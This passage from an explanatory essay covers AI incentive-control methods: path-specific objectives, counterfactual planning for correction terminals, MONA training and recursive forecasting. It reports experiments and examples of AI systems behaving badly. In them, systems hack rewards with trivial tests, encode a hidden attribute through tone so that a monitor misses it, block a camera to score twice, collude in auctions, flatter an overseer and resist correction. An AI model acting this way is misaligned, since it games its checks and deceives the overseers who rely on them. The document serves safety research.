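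In the recommender example, the two figures for opinion are the 7 and 4.5 clicks calculated earlier. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states the definition informally: if the system could choose its effect on a variable separately from its other effects, would that choice matter?

The path test introduced earlier works without such numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that every path from a decision through a variable to a utility node makes an incentive possible. They build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. Utility then equals the decision, so controlling any variable on the path affects utility.

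A system with the same graph may still have no incentive. If agitated users clicked exactly as often as calm ones, the recommender would gain nothing by agitating them. For the same reason, a path doesn't show that the system intends the outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves only that a system can't intentionally cause an outcome unless such a path runs through that outcome.

The path test doesn't need tags on other agents, but it flags far more than manipulation. In a delivery robot's graph, it might flag paths through the robot's battery charge, a lift and a customer's choice to open the door. Developers want the robot to control its battery and the lift. A tag on the customer's choice would show them which incentive to worry about.

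### Leaving out one path

Once developers have found an unwanted incentive, they can try to remove it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to influence variables that developers choose. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. Political opinions are an example, because developers would struggle to write down which opinions users should have. A market price is another, because the law may forbid influencing it deliberately.

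Let a be the system's action and Z the delicate variable. Z_a is the value Z takes if the system does a, and Z_ā is the value it takes under a default action ā. The two objectives are then

Ordinary objective: E[U(a, Z_a)]

Path-specific objective: E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The path-specific objective counts every effect of the action except those that run through Z. In the recommender example, if opinion is delicate and the default is apolitical posts, political posts score 4.5 and apolitical posts score 5, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

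The choice of default matters as much as the choice of prior does under LCDT. If developers chose political posts as the default, the objective would be calculated as if 60% of users were agitated whatever the recommender did. Political posts would then score 7 and apolitical posts 5. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating a policy that developers trust, estimating how the variable would change by itself, or freezing the variable at its current value.

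One test of the idea uses a small simulated world where a system tries to get an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the system can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective assumes that the person stays on the path.

| | Reward | Reward with 11 subtracted for barging |
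|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The ordinary system barges and takes the short way, while the system with the path-specific objective takes the long way. If the second system barges by accident, it takes the short way, which is now open. It therefore still responds to changes in the delicate variable, although it has no incentive to cause them.

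LCDT would not protect this person. The person's position isn't a decision, so LCDT leaves the causal arrow from barging to position in place. If the system expected that its later self might take either the short way or the long way, barging would score higher than going round. A path-specific objective can protect a person's position, health or beliefs, but only if developers think to include them.

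Farquhar and colleagues also used the news recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy or changing how fast loyalty shifted. It added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained, since even random recommendations shift preferences in this simulation.

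The method is harder to use outside a simulation. Developers have to draw the causal graph, at least partly observe the delicate variable, and estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. Deciding which variables are delicate is also an ethical choice.

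### Editing the model for a particular purpose

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) takes a more general approach to planning in a deliberately altered model. LCDT always makes the same kind of edit to the model, whereas developers using counterfactual planning choose an edit for each safety mechanism.

He uses this approach to design an emergency stop button and an interlock that halts a system before an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement). He also designs a terminal through which people can improve the system's reward function, and he suppresses the system's incentive to manipulate that process.

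Editing a system's planning model could remove its incentive to talk people out of correcting it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system will make 100 paperclips at a reward of 1 each, and people at the terminal are about to cut the reward to 0.2. With an accurate planning model, the system can gain 80 by talking them out of it. If the model is edited so that the reward stays at 1 whatever anyone types, it predicts no gain from talking to them. The real terminal still works, so once people enter the correction, the system plans with a reward of 0.2.

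To make this edit, developers only need to find the terminal in the model. They built the terminal, so it should be easier to find than every person who might influence what someone types. However, a system that plans as if the terminal has no effect has no reason to keep it working, so developers would have to add that reason separately.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

MONA, the myopic training method mentioned earlier, changes the training objective and leaves the system's model alone. Sebastian Farquhar led the Google DeepMind team that developed it. Its target is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by behaving in a way its developers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish hacks that need only one step from hacks in which an early step prepares for a later one. The two kinds of training reward a step as follows:

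Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be later but doesn't wait to see what happens. A system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a system can spend a week praising a manager before it sends a report. The effort counts as −1, the manager's approval counts as 10, and the praise raises the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.8. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, praise scores 7 and no praise scores 3. With MONA, the later approval doesn't count towards the first week. If the overseer sees no use in the praise, praise scores −1 and the system doesn't praise the manager. If the overseer thinks praise will improve the working relationship and awards it 2 points, praise scores 1 and the system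 praises the manager.

This works even if the system's model has no tag for the manager, because MONA excludes later rewards whatever produces them. But if the reward for the manager's approval arrives in the same step as the report, MONA doesn't stop the system from flattering the manager. Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to control the current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it. The researchers say that MONA can't solve single-step problems such as telling users what they want to hear.

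MONA also doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes the training incentive for them, but a model might already have goals from earlier training.

### The three test environments

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to repeat one trivial test. Asked to sort a list, the model tested only an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

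Both models received the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from how training assigned credit. The researchers had to tell the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They think this prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

In the loan environment, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

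MONA reached roughly that level, while ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. A monitor checked the summaries for nationality and found almost nothing from either model. But the ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

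One experiment suggests that the monitor had not taught the model to hide information. The researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that earlier training had already made it reluctant to mention nationality.

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which a system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this. A system that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released data, along with a new pilot experiment.

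| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Heath's best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the system from discovering the hack.

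Heath took the figures in the table's first two rows from the original team's data, so the comparison isn't an independent replication. The original team calculated exact approval from a perfect policy. Heath's pilot instead used simple classifiers to estimate whether a step belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. The best run never cheated, but it seldom did the task, and as Heath points out, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. The pilot therefore shows that the software works, but not whether MONA remains safe and useful when approval is imperfect.

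Farquhar and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested imperfect approval themselves, by adding random noise to the exact approval in Camera Dropbox. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon at which the system usually did the task without blocking the camera. The horizon had to be longer than one step, but when it was too long, the system blocked the camera again.

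A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two systems bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their bids, but went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

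### What MONA gives up

MONA depends on the overseer judging a step before seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on decisions by a separate, fixed model, the hack returned, and the system learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that model. The same problem could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market, because traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why they predicted it.

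In the safest version, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which excludes any strategy they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers can often be less strict and judge a step by how useful they predict it will be if the system continues the task. At the other extreme, an overseer could let the task run to the end and base approval on the result, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

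MONA therefore gives up some performance by design. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but proved brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In theory, perfect approval leads to an optimal policy, and approval based on how an expert would continue leads to results at least as good as the expert's. Neither theorem provides a way to obtain approval of that quality for a task that people don't understand.

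The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They thought the method's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks once developers could no longer do so.

### Long-range answers from a myopic system

Even if MONA makes a system safely short-sighted, people may still want its predictions about distant events. If a system optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon, and someone asks it in August about a November election, it has no incentive to be accurate and may write whatever looks most impressive in August. Redwood Research's recursive forecasting, the chain of predictions described earlier, addresses this problem.

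In Redwood Research's example, the system instead makes a chain of monthly predictions, ending with an October forecast of the result. If the August system expects a mistake in September, it should also expect the September system to have a reason to avoid it. The August system's best strategy is therefore to forecast the real result.

A shared bias can accumulate along the chain. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the system always answers 3 percentage points higher than it expects the next answer to be. It will say 53% in October, 56% in September and 59% in August. Training can correct this, because each answer is visibly 3 points above its target.

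MONA keeps real outcomes out of the reward, whereas recursive forecasting depends on them, and this creates risks that Redwood Research lists:

- An AI system that had seized control of the rewards could pay for false answers, which would also distort forecasts made before the takeover.
- The system may predict a measurement that it expects to be wrong. Asked which safety test will work best, it could name the one that scores best on an artificial benchmark.
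- A published forecast can make itself come true. If several AI companies read that their competitors will speed up, each may speed up in response.
- If developers train another system to obtain favourable forecasts, that system may learn to tamper with the measurements.
- The system has to believe that developers will really check its answers and pay the promised rewards.

Redwood Research mentions LCDT as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, because it would make the system ignore its influence on readers. In the example of the AI companies, LCDT would need a tag on each company's decision. Recursive forecasting needs no tags, but it does not protect against manipulation. It is still a proposal, and the post reports no experiments.

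### Where tags help

Tags let developers choose which plans to discourage. A recommender with a path-specific objective can still try to earn users' loyalty, and a robot can still plan to use a lift. MONA discourages harmless plans as well as manipulative ones if the overseer understands neither.

Developers can also catch missed tags if the graph's variables are named. They could run the path test on the whole graph, list every untagged variable that the system might have an incentive to control, and check whether any of them is a person's decision. In the report example, the list would include the manager's approval even if it had no tag. But if a learned model represented the manager as a thousand unnamed parts, the list could contain all thousand and nobody could interpret it. MONA would still be usable in that case, because the overseer judges the system's actions and doesn't have to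 read its model.

Developers could also combine MONA with a path-specific objective, which can remove the single-step manipulation that MONA leaves in place if developers can identify the variable involved. For the recommender, they could hold opinions at a default value within each step and use MONA across steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better human oversight, which developers would need anyway for variables nobody had thought to mark.

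### Where tags do harm

Missed tags are dangerous because they improve the system's measured performance, as the flattering report showed. MONA has a similar weakness when an overseer approves a step without understanding it. But another person can review that step and the reasons for approving it, which isn't possible with a missing tag in an opaque model.

Like LCDT, a path-specific objective can leave out harm to people. Suppose the system in the ice cream example could run past the person at full speed. This would earn 2, while the long way earns 1, but it would knock the person into the river. The path-specific objective is still calculated as if the person is on the path, so running past scores higher, and the system harms the person without using them.

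Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recognise this problem and say that their method is safe only for "stable" variables, meaning that unintended effects on them are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people encounter many competing influences. A person's physical safety clearly isn't stable, so developers should use methods that ignore influence mainly for beliefs and choices, and penalise physical harm directly. An overseer using MONA can do this by refusing to approve a step that would hurt someone, but only if the overseer foresees the injury.

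A system that represents people accurately enough to tag them may also be better at manipulating them. Williams and colleagues' models used background details to identify gullible users, so information about users can make manipulation more selective. But the researchers did not compare models that represented users accurately with models that represented them poorly.

The recommender simulation comes closer to measuring this. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy for hidden incentives, slowed learning at first and reduced the drift in users' preferences. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and preferences then drifted further. Better prediction came with more influence on users, largely because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. Because the simulation builds in that response,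 the result is weak evidence about real people.

More recent experiments don't show whether models that predict others better also manipulate them more. In the 2025 loan task, a model learned to influence another model's decision through tone, but nobody measured how well it could predict that decision. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reports that models have more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones, but this doesn't show whether a more accurate understanding of the person would have raised the success rate. Comparing older and newer language models wouldn't answer the question either, because newer ones may be better at both predicting people and writing persuasively. Researchers would need to give copies of the same model different amounts of information about their users, train them on the same rewards, and measure both how well each copy predicts those users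 and how often it manipulates them.
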